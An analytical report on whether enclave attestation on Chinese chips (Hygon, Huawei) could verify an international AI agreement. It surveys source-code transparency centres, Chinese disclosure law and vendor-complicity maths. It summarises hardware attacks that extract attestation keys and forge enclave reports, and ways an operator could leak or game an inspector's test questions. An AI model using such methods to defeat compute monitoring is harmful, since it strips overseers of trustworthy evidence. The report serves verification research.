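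In April 2026, ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack on AMD processors that requires neither old firmware nor soldering. According to Tom's Hardware, a malicious host can interfere with how the processor routes memory traffic during boot, then read and change a guest's memory and forge its reports. The researchers reported a success rate of 100 per cent. CSV3 protects memory differently from AMD's SEV-SNP, so the attack may not work on it. But CSV3 also depends on the processor setting up its memory correctly before any guest starts, and no public test shows whether a malicious host can interfere with that setup.

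### Tapping the memory

The processor encrypts a guest's data before sending it to memory. In the systems that researchers attacked in 2025, the encrypted data $C$ depends only on the key $K$, the address $a$ and the original data $P$:

$$C = E(K, a, P)$$

The same data at the same address therefore always encrypts to the same ciphertext. Someone who watches the connection can notice when a value repeats and gradually learn which ciphertext matches which value, without breaking the cipher. Someone who can also redirect the traffic can make the processor accept old data or data from another address.

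Both use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to Intel's choice to protect more memory. Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel gave up some of that protection to cover a terabyte on servers.

| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of hardware | What the researchers obtained |
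|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under 50 euros | Read and write access to Intel enclaves; a genuine AMD report for a guest with a backdoor |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel's SGX enclaves |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys for Intel's SGX and TDX; signing keys from inside an AMD guest |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the TEE.fail team built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attacker must also control the host's operating system, which an operator already does, and the attack takes about three minutes. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped to develop Battering RAM, says that attack leaves no trace and could be used for government surveillance.

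The Intel machines in the TEE.fail tests had every security update, and Intel's status check rated them as fully trusted. Chuang and colleagues also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran AI programs with no protection. An inspector who accepted Intel and Nvidia reports paired in this way could believe that an approved program was controlling a particular GPU when the two were in different buildings.

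AMD's attestation key did not leak in these tests. AMD's secure processor has its own memory inside the chip, while Intel signs its reports with software that runs in ordinary encrypted memory, where an interposer can observe it. Hygon follows AMD's layout, so its platform endorsement key is probably safe from this attack.

The private key that a CSV guest uses to sign its later messages to the inspector is more exposed, because it sits in the server's main memory. On an AMD machine, Chuang and colleagues extracted keys of this kind from a guest running a carefully written cryptographic library. If the same attack worked on a Hygon server, an operator could let the guest produce one genuine report, steal its key, and then sign false training logs in its name for months.

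Replacing AES with SM4 would make no difference, because these attacks do not break the cipher. CSV3 stops the host's software from reading a guest's memory through the processor, but an interposer works outside the processor and can redirect a request after the isolation hardware has approved it. CSV3 therefore remains vulnerable unless Hygon's encryption varies with time or the processor can detect altered and outdated data. Hygon's engineers describe CSV3 in terms of isolation, and no public test shows whether it has either protection.

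TrustZone on Huawei's Kunpeng chips controls access to memory but doesn't encrypt it. Unless Huawei has added encryption, an interposer could read the data without a dictionary. If the virtCCA software keeps its attestation key in that memory, the key would be exposed too. Huawei's Ascend chips have their memory in the same package as the processor, so there is no slot for an interposer. Reaching the connections between them would take a well-equipped laboratory, but the data there may also be unencrypted.

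Some companies that rely on enclaves have responded by accepting only processors they know are in secure data centres. Chuang and colleagues suggest this defence, but it depends on somebody other than the attacker guarding the building. The equivalent for an inspector would be to control physical access to the servers from the factory onwards.

### Who has tested the Chinese chips?

The survey of earlier work in Shen and Qin covers more than 20 attacks on AMD's technology or reviews of it, and none of them involves a Hygon chip. Research on Intel's enclaves is at least as extensive. Much less exists on Nvidia's, which are newer and run closed firmware. For the Chinese designs, the public literature in Chinese and English contains almost nothing from independent testers:

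| Technology | Independent security tests in public |
|---|---|
| Hygon CSV, CSV2 and CSV3 | None on a Hygon processor |
| Kunpeng TrustZone and virtCCA | None on a server; some work on Huawei phones |
| Ascend firmware and NPU TEE | None; GuardAIn came mostly from Huawei's own researchers |

Research on a Huawei phone gives some idea of what testing Kunpeng servers might find. In 2020, German researchers reverse-engineered the phone's TrustZone software and found serious flaws in its design and code. Kunpeng servers use different hardware and newer software, so these flaws may not apply to them. The researchers could do the work because anyone could buy the phone.

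Hygon may also have inherited some of AMD's weaknesses. The Linux kernel lists Hygon processors alongside AMD's early Zen chips as vulnerable to Retbleed, a 2022 attack that leaks data by manipulating a processor's predictions about which instruction comes next. The entry concerns the main cores, not CSV's firmware or keys.

The lack of published attacks on CSV is poor evidence that it is secure. When Buhren and Krachenfels broke the secure processors of AMD's second and third EPYC generations in 2021, they knew of no earlier published flaw in either that affected SEV. After AMD published part of its secure processor's firmware in 2023, an outside researcher found several mistakes, including typing errors and missing input checks. Hygon has published its Linux patches and report library, but not the firmware that signs the reports.

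China has researchers who could test CSV. *Secure Encrypted Virtualization is Unsecure!* (Du, Ying and colleagues, 2017), by engineers at a Shanghai company, analysed AMD's SEV design before servers with it were on sale. It showed that a host could gain full control of a guest by moving encrypted blocks around in memory, and simulated the attack on a desktop chip with related encryption. Nine years later, the Chinese Academy of Sciences team attacked real AMD servers. Chinese laboratories may well have tested Hygon's chips for the company or the government, but a foreign verifier can't assess unpublished results.

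### What Chinese researchers may tell foreigners

China's rules make security flaws less likely to be published. Under regulations in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its hardware or software must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the company has a fix, unless they have consulted the company and the authorities have assessed the case. They also may not give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker.

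Shen and Qin could send their findings to AMD because AMD makes the product. If they had found the same flaw in a Hygon chip, the rules would have let them tell Hygon but not a US inspector. The condition about fixes is a particular problem for a root of trust, because nobody can patch boot code in read-only memory. Hygon might never have a fix, and publication could then depend on Hygon and the authorities.

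In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. One of the company's engineers had found the flaw and reported it to Log4j's developers abroad. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that flaws sent to the ministry also reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency. US agencies keep some flaws secret too, but American law doesn't generally require private researchers to report what they find to the government.

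This could create a serious imbalance in an AI agreement. If a Hygon engineer discovered that one firmware build lets the host read a guest's memory, Chinese officials could know within two days and let an operator use the flaw on declared servers. The inspector would keep accepting reports from that build, because no public list would show that it should be rejected.

The two governments could reduce this imbalance by agreeing on a laboratory that buys Hygon, Kunpeng and Ascend servers from ordinary stock, attacks them, and reports to both sides on the same day. China would have to exempt the laboratory from its ban on telling foreigners about unpublished flaws. The laboratory would also need the right to test each new firmware build before an operator installed it on declared machines, because a clean result for one build is weak evidence about the next.

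## What have source-code transparency centres shown foreign reviewers?

A laboratory testing a new firmware build would find more flaws if it could also read the source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler turns into a runnable binary. Two companies that Western governments distrust have let foreign reviewers read their source code. Huawei opened the code of its telephone network equipment to British reviewers in 2010, and Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, has run review centres in several countries since 2018. Neither programme covered enclaves, but an inspector who asked Hygon or Huawei for firmware source code would meet many of the same problems.

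### Why reading the code is not enough

Suppose Hygon lets the inspector read the source of its secure processor's firmware, and she finds nothing wrong. The servers in the data centre run a binary that Hygon compiled earlier, possibly from different source. To check that the binary came from the source she read, she can compile that source herself and see whether she gets the same binary.

Even an honest program can fail this check. Suppose the source contains a line that prints the time of compilation:

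`printf("Built at " __TIME__);`

The compiler replaces `__TIME__` with the time on the computer's clock. If Hygon compiles the program at 10:14:07 and the inspector compiles it at 15:32:50, the binaries may differ in only five bytes, but their SM3 hashes will look unrelated. She can't tell from the hashes alone whether a clock reading or a backdoor caused the difference. If both sides instead insert an agreed time, such as the time of the last change to the source, they get the same binary and hash.

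Folder names and the order in which a computer lists its files can cause similar differences. SRLabs (2025), a security company that reviewed tools for removing these differences, describes a reproducible build as one that always produces the same output from the same source and build environment. Reproducible Builds (2019), the project behind those tools, says the purpose is to let several parties compile the same source separately and agree on whether anyone has tampered with the result.

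The build environment includes the compiler, which could itself be compromised. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to the programs it builds. If Hygon supplied such a compiler, the inspector's binary would match Hygon's and both would contain the backdoor. She could guard against this by building the compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then using the result to build the firmware.

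A match shows the verifier which source produced the binary. She still has to confirm that the server runs that binary, and repeat the work for every update. British reviewers had trouble with each of these steps.

### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned it and agreed its budget, but its staff needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services. An oversight board has supervised the centre since 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chairs the board, a Huawei executive is deputy chair, and telephone companies have seats.

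The centre was small for its task. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), it had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. It aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. Few people had both the skills and a background that would pass vetting. Three recruits failed their clearance in 2017 and one in 2018.

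Huawei had 30 days to answer a request for source code and 12 weeks to deliver hardware. The board reported in its *Annual Report 2021* that Huawei had delivered hardware late for six of nine requests in 2020, but found that the delays had not affected the centre's work. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and reported no major concerns for 2018 or 2019. In the 2021 report, however, the board complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

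Since 2012, the centre had normally reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected telephone companies and Huawei's headquarters at the same time, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020*. If a flaw was nationally significant, the centre could delay giving Huawei the details until British networks had protected themselves, as it did in 2019. A centre for AI servers would need the same right, because under China's 2021 rules a vendor that learned of a flaw from the inspector's reviewers would have two days to tell the Chinese ministry.

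### What the British reviewers found

The reviewers found many faults, which the NCSC attributed to poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference. In 2018, the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British telephone companies.

One study compared two releases of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. The older release contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, the cryptographic library, in four versions. Huawei cut this to six copies in the newer release, which still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

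The reviewers also counted calls to functions that copy data in memory. A safe version takes the size of the destination as well as the amount to copy, and does not write past the end. An unsafe version doesn't check, so an attacker who sends too much data may be able to overwrite part of the program. On a circuit board that handled outside connections, about 11 per cent of the calls to one family of copying functions were unsafe, as were 22 per cent of the calls to another.

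Huawei's programmers had written definitions that told the compiler to replace some calls to safe functions with calls to unsafe ones and discard the destination size. Someone reading the main program would see the safe name and could easily miss the definition in another file. The HCSEC Oversight Board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. A developer could use the same trick to hide a backdoor from an inspector.

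Source access let a few dozen people find hundreds of problems and press Huawei to fix them. It helped less with judging intent, because a deliberate backdoor can look just like an accidentally omitted length check. A government that wanted to attack a network full of accidental flaws would also not need to plant any.

Huawei said it was committed to addressing the board's 2018 findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Puts Huawei on the Naughty Step for Security Issues*. It later promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. Over the next two years, the board saw fixes to particular products but no convincing change in how Huawei wrote software, and it concluded that overall quality had not improved in 2020.

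### Did the reviewed code match the product?

The centre first tried to rebuild a Huawei product in 2011 and failed because the source code was incomplete. Staff at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the parts related to features that British companies had bought. Huawei committed to providing the full code in December 2016 and appears to have done so since 2017. Vetted British specialists had therefore spent about six years reviewing source code that could not be used to rebuild the products in British networks.

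The board nevertheless concluded in its 2017 report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, that the risks had been "sufficiently mitigated". A year later, its *Annual Report 2018* offered only "limited assurance", partly because Huawei itself could not reliably build the same binary twice.

| Report | Product evaluations in the previous year | Result of rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | One of four trial products worked |
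| 2019 | 39 | Impractical at any useful scale |
| 2020 | 42 | Eight builds verified, as a special project |
| 2021 | 24 | Eight builds, as the NCSC expected |

The reviewers traced the failures to the way Huawei compiled its software. Its virtual machines still held files from earlier builds. Some of its tools were long out of support, and some gave different results depending on the computer's settings. The reviewers verified the one trial product that did rebuild correctly, but nobody in Britain was using it because it depended on versions of other software that British networks didn't have.

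The British standard was also looser than the one in the timestamp example. The centre looked for binary equivalence, which allows two files to differ if somebody can explain every difference. This would be enough for the inspector if she had Hygon's released binary, because she could explain the differences between it and her own build, then use the hash of Hygon's file as her reference value. If she had only a hash from an attestation report, she would need an exact match.

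By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, which gave evidence that it had inspected the software used in some of Huawei's UK products. But Huawei had achieved this through a separate effort for the UK, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. Huawei then promised equivalence from December 2020 for every official release of the network products it sold in the UK.

In 2019 the centre had extra work because it had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four British telephone companies. Huawei said they all came from one global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so it couldn't rely on other countries' reviews.

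Hardware eventually became the greater difficulty. After the United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, Huawei began replacing American components, and the centre found that it would need more people and equipment to examine the new hardware. The United States tightened the restrictions in May 2020. The NCSC was worried about equipment whose chips had changed, even though the centre could still read the source code. It advised telephone companies to stop buying certain products because it might no longer be able to provide enough assurance about them. In July the British government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks by the end of 2027.

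Huawei has opened other centres, including one in Bonn in 2018, one in Brussels in March 2019 and a larger one in Dongguan, China, in 2021. It invites customers to examine and test products there. These centres have no public counterpart to the British oversight board, so outsiders cannot easily learn what visitors asked for, what Huawei refused or what the visitors found. The Banbury reports are therefore much better evidence for a foreign verifier than the number of centres.

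### Kaspersky's centres

Kaspersky started its Global Transparency Initiative in October 2017, after the US Department of Homeland Security banned its products from federal agencies over alleged ties to Russian intelligence. According to Fortune (2017), the company promised an independent review of its source code and three centres, in the United States, Europe and Asia. It opened the first in Zurich in 2018.

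By February 2026 Kaspersky listed 13 centres, in cities such as Madrid, Riyadh, Seoul and São Paulo. Malaysia's cybersecurity agency first hosted the centre there, according to Kaspersky's *Global Transparency Initiative status update*. A centre in Woburn, Massachusetts, was on Kaspersky's 2023 list but not its 2026 list.

Government experts and business customers can choose between three levels of review, which Kaspersky names after ski runs:

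| Level | What a visitor sees |
|---|---|
| Blue | An overview of the company's practices, also available remotely |
| Red | The most critical parts of the source code |
| Black | A deeper review that requires more technical skill |

ME News' *Kaspersky introduces new Transparency Center format, opening two more facilities in Europe* describes the two more demanding levels of review. Security MEA's *Kaspersky expands its network of Transparency Centers* says all the options are read-only. Visitors can also examine software updates and the antivirus program's threat detection rules. Kaspersky has offered to rebuild the program from source for visitors so they can compare the result with the released version. This addresses the problem that held up the British reviewers for years, but a short visit is a much weaker check than a permanent staff with its own tools.

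Kaspersky also moved some of its data processing to Zurich, where it now handles suspicious and previously unknown files that its programs in a number of regions send for analysis. It gave Switzerland's neutrality and data protection laws as reasons for the move. It also cites outside audits of its data security and internal controls.

In 2018 Kaspersky announced that it would assemble and sign its products in Switzerland too. This would make secret tampering harder if people independent of the company watched the process and controlled the signing key. If Kaspersky's own staff ran it, foreign customers would depend on the company as much as before.

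### Why two governments excluded Kaspersky anyway

In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security advised users to replace Kaspersky's antivirus software. It argued that antivirus programs have extensive rights over a computer and keep an encrypted connection to their maker that customers cannot check. It said the Russian government could force Kaspersky to attack its customers, or could use Kaspersky's systems without the company's knowledge. The office did not claim to have found a backdoor. Kaspersky replied that the warning was political and was not based on a technical assessment of its products. It challenged the warning in court and lost in April 2022.

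The US Commerce Department used similar reasoning when it banned sales of Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024. It cited Russian jurisdiction over the company, the software's access to customers' data, and Kaspersky's ability to install malicious software or withhold updates. It concluded that no measure short of a ban would be enough. Kaspersky objected that the decision was based on the political climate and "theoretical concerns", and said it had offered to let a trusted third party verify the security of its products.

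Kaspersky was right that neither government had published evidence of malicious code in its products. But the governments mainly worried about what Russia might order the company to do next, which a code review could not have shown. An antivirus program can receive new detection rules several times a day, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has no basis for predicting what the company will send the next day, especially if a war has started by then.

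The same argument applies less strongly to a Chinese vendor's firmware. Firmware is updated far less often than antivirus rules, and an agreement could bar operators from installing an update until the inspector's team had reviewed it. Antivirus customers can't wait for a review, because they need the latest rules to protect them from new attacks.

### What would carry over to enclave firmware?

A secure processor's firmware should be easier to review than a telephone network's. It is much smaller, and every chip of the same model can run the same build, so one review could cover thousands of servers. The inspector could also ask for reproducible builds from the start, with a fixed compiler and written build instructions. The British instead tried to repair the vendor's process afterwards.

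Source access could quickly settle some open questions about Hygon. Reviewers could see whether the firmware checks that points lie on the SM2 curve. AMD's firmware lacked a similar check in 2019. They could also see how the firmware generates the random number for each signature, whether it has a command that exports a private key, and whether it enforces the ban on debugging.

It would be harder to confirm which firmware a given chip is running. In AMD's design, on which Hygon's is based, the secure processor loads its firmware from a flash memory chip on the motherboard. If Hygon does the same, the inspector could read the flash chip with her own equipment and compare its contents with her build, except for the vendor's signature, which she can't reproduce. If the firmware is encrypted, she would need Hygon to supply the decryption key or decrypt a copy under supervision. AMD's design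 also lets the host load newer firmware after the machine starts, so the flash chip may not hold the firmware that the secure processor is running.

The build number in Hygon's version 2 report would not show that the running firmware is the build the inspector reviewed, because the firmware itself supplies the number. Hygon could sign a different binary that gives the same number, and the inspector's review would not help her detect it.

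A hash of the firmware, measured by the chip's permanent boot code, would be better evidence than a number. With DICE, which Huawei describes for Ascend, the chip's keys also change whenever the firmware does. But the vendor could issue a certificate for the dishonest firmware's key. The inspector would also have to trust that the boot code in the chip is the code she has read, and confirming this requires physically comparing chips with their drawings.

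| What the inspector wants to know | Can source review and a rebuild answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does this build contain known kinds of flaw? | Largely |
| Did this source produce this binary? | Yes, with a reproducible build and a compiler she trusts |
| Is this server running the binary? | Only with evidence from the flash memory or the boot code |
| Does the chip match its design? | No |
| Did anyone keep a copy of the signing key? | No |

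The clearest limit of source-code review is that it cannot establish whether chips' signing keys were kept secret. The vendor could hand over all its factory software, and the code might have each chip generate its own key and never release it. But an engineer could have run a different program on the production line for a week without leaving any trace in that source. Observers could watch the factory make new chips, but they would learn nothing reliable about the ones already in data centres.

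Updates would also need firm rules, because even a well-meant repair can make a system less secure. When Huawei fixed the serious flaws that the British centre found in its fixed-line equipment in 2019, it added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections. An agreement could require review before installation, except in emergencies. The inspector would treat reports from machines running an emergency build as unverified until her team had finished reviewing it.

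### Certificates that leave out the SM algorithms

Common Criteria certification is another way to have outsiders look inside a product. From level EAL4 upward, the laboratory tests the product and examines its source code or circuit design, but the public sees only the report. Since one laboratory's work can serve many countries, an inspector might hope to avoid doing her own review.

Huawei has such a certificate for the BMC software on its servers. The Dutch scheme certified version 3.03.00.21 at EAL4+ in November 2022, according to *Comparing certificates*, a page in sec-certs' database of text extracted from certification documents. Even if the inspector's server runs that version, she would have to find out whether the evaluation covered the part of the BMC that performs the TPCM's measurements.

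Security chips often reach higher levels, but those levels may not cover Chinese cryptography. According to the certification reports for three Chinese chips, all tested by the Dutch laboratory SGS Brightsight, the evaluations exclude the SM algorithms because there are "no security claims" about them. sec-certs gives this wording for two of the chips, both from the state-owned company CEC Huada.

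| Chip | Certification report | Level | Algorithms outside the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodix GEOP01 | NSCIB-CC-0583946-CR (2023) | EAL5+ | SM2, SM3, SM4, SM9 |
| CEC Huada CIU98M50 | NSCIB-CC-2300121-01-CR (2024) | EAL6+ | SM1, SM2, SM3, SM4, SM7, SM9, Ed25519 |
| CEC Huada CIU9872B_01 | NSCIB-CC-2400053-01-CR (2025) | EAL6+ | SM1, SM2, SM3, SM4 |

The vendor chooses which security claims to make, so this wording doesn't mean that the laboratory found the algorithms weak. A Chinese vendor may see little reason to pay a European laboratory to test SM2 when Chinese regulators require their own tests.

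The omission is serious for attestation, though. The evaluators tested the first CEC Huada chip's protection of AES and RSA keys, for example, against attackers with considerable skill and equipment. But the same chip's SM2 circuit could leak part of each random number through its power consumption, and the certificate would still be correct. An attacker who collected enough signatures could then compute the private key and forge reports. The claims for all three chips cover the random number generator that SM2 depends on, but not the code that turns its output into a signature.

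An agreement could require vendors to add SM2 signing to the claims for any chip that signs attestations, and the laboratory could then test it as it tests RSA. The inspector should not expect this to show whether keys have been copied. A high-level evaluation includes checks on how the developer protects its designs and secrets, but these are meant to catch thieves and careless staff. The evaluators assume that the company wants its product to be secure.

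## Which treaty checks could rest on the inspected state's own vendor?

The Chinese chipmaker Hygon has strong reason to stop a thief from forging its attestation reports, but much less reason to stop the Chinese government. An attestation from a Chinese vendor could therefore be good evidence for one part of an AI agreement and nearly worthless for another. For each check, the inspector should ask who might cheat and whether that party can direct the vendor.

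The question of whether a check can rest on the inspected party's own vendor rarely comes up in ordinary commerce. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* explains that cloud operators control their vendors and supply chains, while their customers see little of either. An inspector would see no more than a customer does.

| Task | Who relies on the attestation | Who might cheat | Can the cheat direct a Chinese vendor? |
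|---|---|---|---|
| Keep China's model weights from visiting inspectors | China | The inspector | No |
| Catch a company that hides work from Beijing | The Chinese government | The company | Usually not |
| Keep the inspector's test questions secret | The United States | The operator or the Chinese state | The state probably can |
| Show that the state ran no banned training job | The United States | The Chinese state | Probably |

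### What Beijing could ask of a vendor

Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires Chinese companies to help state intelligence work, qualified by the phrase "in accordance with the law", and Article 14 allows the intelligence agencies to demand that help. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* calls the law the first official authorisation of intelligence work in the People's Republic. It adds that the agencies are expected under the law to support Party rule and the state's economic and social interests, so the duty to help them extends well beyond wars and terrorist plots.

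Other laws are less direct. Article 7 of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023, China Daily translation) requires all enterprises to guard against espionage and maintain national security. Article 41 requires telecoms, internet and delivery companies to assist espionage investigations, but does not mention chipmakers. For an inspector, the law may matter mainly because it discourages whistleblowing. A Hygon engineer who told an inspector that the company had signed a false report might be accused of harming national security.

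Article 31 of China's Cryptography Law forbids the cryptography regulator and other relevant departments from demanding source code or similar proprietary information from makers of commercial cryptography. That would help Hygon refuse a regulator that asked for its firmware, but it is much less clear that it would help against an intelligence agency that asked for one cryptographic signature.

China and Huawei deny that these laws turn companies into instruments of the state. In March 2019 Premier Li Keqiang said that China had not asked its companies to spy on other countries and never would. Officials also point to Article 8 of the intelligence law, which requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in January 2019 that no Chinese law required companies to install backdoors and that no government had ever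 asked Huawei for improper information. Huawei had already given US regulators an opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which argued that Chinese law did not authorise the government to order companies to install backdoors.

Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the opinion addressed the wrong question. He argued that what the statutes authorise matters less than whether a Chinese company could refuse the government and get a court to back it. The government can also punish a company without going to court, as with the suspension it imposed on Alibaba Cloud after the Log4j flaw.

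Huawei's assurances also concern spying on customers rather than deceiving inspectors. Ren promised that Huawei would side with its customers if a government asked it to spy on them. In an inspection, the customer is the operator, whom a false report would protect, so Huawei could deceive the inspector without breaking Ren's promise.

The state also has influence over Hygon through ownership, since a Chengdu state group and the supercomputer maker Sugon are large shareholders. Huawei says its employees own the company. Clarke and the economist Christopher Balding pointed out in 2019 that a trade union committee held about 99 per cent of the shares, and argued that this could amount to state ownership because Chinese unions answer to the Party. Huawei replied that the union only administers the employees' shares and has no part in running the business. The dispute matters little for attestation,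 since the government can license, prosecute and buy from a company without owning it.

On this evidence, an inspector has no good reason to expect Hygon or Huawei to refuse an order from Beijing, though none of it shows that either company has ever signed a false attestation.

### Keeping the weights from the inspector

Suppose an agreement lets the inspector test a Chinese company's model for dangerous abilities, but the company fears that she will copy the weights. Both sides review a test program, and the company's staff start it in a CSV guest on a Hygon server. The staff send the guest the key to the encrypted weights only after checking its attestation report.

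To steal the weights, the inspector would have to run a different program and obtain a Hygon report for the approved program. The US government can't order Hygon to sign that report. It might try to steal a key, but the server is in a building guarded by the Chinese, so the inspector would have little chance to attack the hardware.

The approved program could still leak secrets through its results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), suggests limiting the output to something like "pass" or "fail". A model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters has 1.6 trillion bits of weights. A million tests that each return one bit can reveal at most a million bits, less than a millionth of the total. A million bits could still hold a short description of a training method, so the company's engineers would still have to read the test program carefully.

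A Chinese root of trust suits this task well, and better than an American one would, because China would have to wonder whether an American vendor was helping the inspector. The United States loses nothing by agreeing to it, provided nobody treats the same report as proof that the test was fair.

The claim that the tested model is the one the company sells is separate and much weaker, because the company could load a tamer model for the verifier to test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes checking that the code and weights in the enclave match those used in training or deployment. On a Hygon server, the evidence for a match would be hashes signed by Hygon's firmware, and Hygon is Chinese, as is the party with a motive to lie.

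### Catching a company that cheats its own government

Suppose Beijing has agreed to a cap on training runs and means to keep it, but a Chinese cloud company that rents out Hygon servers wants to exceed the cap in secret. The company has no authority over Hygon, so it would have to bribe someone there or attack its own chips, as researchers have attacked AMD's.

The Chinese government can check Hygon and the data centres that use its chips far more easily than a foreign inspector can. It can audit Hygon's factory, question its engineers and send police to a data centre. If it finds an unsafe firmware build, it can order every operator to replace it. Hygon's attestation would give the government useful evidence, about as good as what commercial customers get from AMD or Intel.

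The main exception is a company that runs its own chips. Huawei rents out its Ascend accelerators through Huawei Cloud, so it would be vouching for itself in any report from one of those machines. Beijing would need to hold the signing keys itself or have another body check the firmware. Local governments are a more awkward case, because a city that owned shares in a chipmaker and also wanted its data centre to succeed might pressure the vendor without Beijing's knowledge.

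The United States would benefit indirectly from China's domestic attestation. An inspector who discovers a banned training run has to work out whether the company acted alone or the state was behind it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, since they should normally notice them before a foreign inspector does. A government that said nothing would then come under suspicion too. Domestic attestation would strengthen that suspicion, because Chinese officials could hardly claim they had no means of knowing if every declared server sent Beijing a signed report each hour.

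But someone would have to discover the violation first. Beijing would receive the reports and could choose which ones to pass on, so the inspector could use this system to assign blame more easily than to detect cheating.

### Keeping the inspector's questions secret

A test of a model's abilities loses much of its value once the developer has seen the questions, because the developer can train the model on the answers. The inspector could encrypt her questions and release the key only to an approved guest on a Chinese server, much as the company did with its weights. In this case, though, she would be relying on Hygon to keep the questions secret from its own government.

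The verifier should not rely on the inspected state's own vendor to protect any question she wants to use again. A firmware build that copied the questions out of the guest virtual machine could report the same measurements as one that did not. Because copying leaves the originals in place, she might never find out. Once a question leaks, no later security update can make it secret again.

She could look for signs of a leak afterwards by comparing the model's scores on old and new questions. Suppose a new version of the model correctly answers 60 per cent of 500 fresh questions, but 75 per cent of 500 equally hard ones she used the year before. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide less than once in a million comparisons. But a careful developer could avoid the gap by training the model on the general subject of the stolen questions instead of their exact answers. So the comparison might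 deter crude cheating, but it would not protect the questions.

In practice, the verifier should not reuse a test question once it has reached a Chinese machine. With a bank of 10,000 questions and 500 in each test, the verifier could run 20 tests before having to write more. This works for ordinary questions about coding or mathematics, but it would be reckless for questions about biological weapons, because some might teach whoever reads them something dangerous.

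Using each question only once also doesn't make the results trustworthy. If the vendor helps, the operator could read the questions as they arrive, have experts or another model answer them, and return those answers as the tested model's own. An enclave rooted in a Chinese vendor can therefore at best keep secret questions from a Chinese company that has no help from the vendor or the state.

### Showing that the state did not cheat

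The hardest claim for China to prove is that the state itself did not run a banned training job. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) points out that proving a negative claim like this often requires an exhaustive search for every way the activity could be taking place. The state also has the most power over the vendor.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that power matters. Let $p$ be the chance of cheating that the inspector assumes before she sees a report, and let $q$ be the chance that a cheat could obtain a clean one. Assume that an honest state always gets a clean report. After she receives one, the chance that China is cheating is

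$$P(\text{cheating} \mid \text{clean report}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 10 per cent and a cheat fools an honest vendor 5 per cent of the time. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the vendor is complicit, in which case the cheat always succeeds, then $q = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.525$.

| What the vendor would do for a cheating state | Chance of a clean report despite cheating | Chance of cheating after a clean report |
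|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help | 5% | About 0.6% |
| Sign anything on request | 100% | 10% |
| Help, with probability one half | 52.5% | About 5.5% |

If Hygon signs anything on request, the report doesn't change the inspector's suspicion. In the mixed case, it roughly halves her suspicion, to 5.5 per cent. Even if Hygon made its chips impossible to fool without its help, that figure would fall only to 5.3 per cent.

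More reports don't help much either, because a vendor willing to sign one false report will probably sign eleven more. After twelve clean reports, the figure is again about 5.3 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent with a single report, the inspector would have to be about 96 per cent sure that Hygon would refuse to help a cheating state, and nothing in the public record on Chinese vendors would justify that confidence.

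A report that counted against China would deserve more weight than one that cleared it. If a Hygon chip signed a measurement of a banned program, the state would have had no motive to fake it, and the inspector could reasonably treat it as an admission until China explained it. A Chinese root of trust could therefore help expose careless cheating by the state, though it can't by itself show that the state is innocent.

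### How verification studies treat the inspected party's chips

Most recent studies of AI verification assume that the vendor may be complicit. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which a government coordinates collusion among its chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya also assumes that a government acts together with all its domestic companies. He doubts that either side would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

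Sources disagree about which checks could rest on the inspected state's own vendor, and Cankaya's rule is the strictest. Each side should distrust any processor it did not make at home, even after inspecting it. He notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Under this rule, the United States could not rely on a Hygon processor, nor China on an Intel one.

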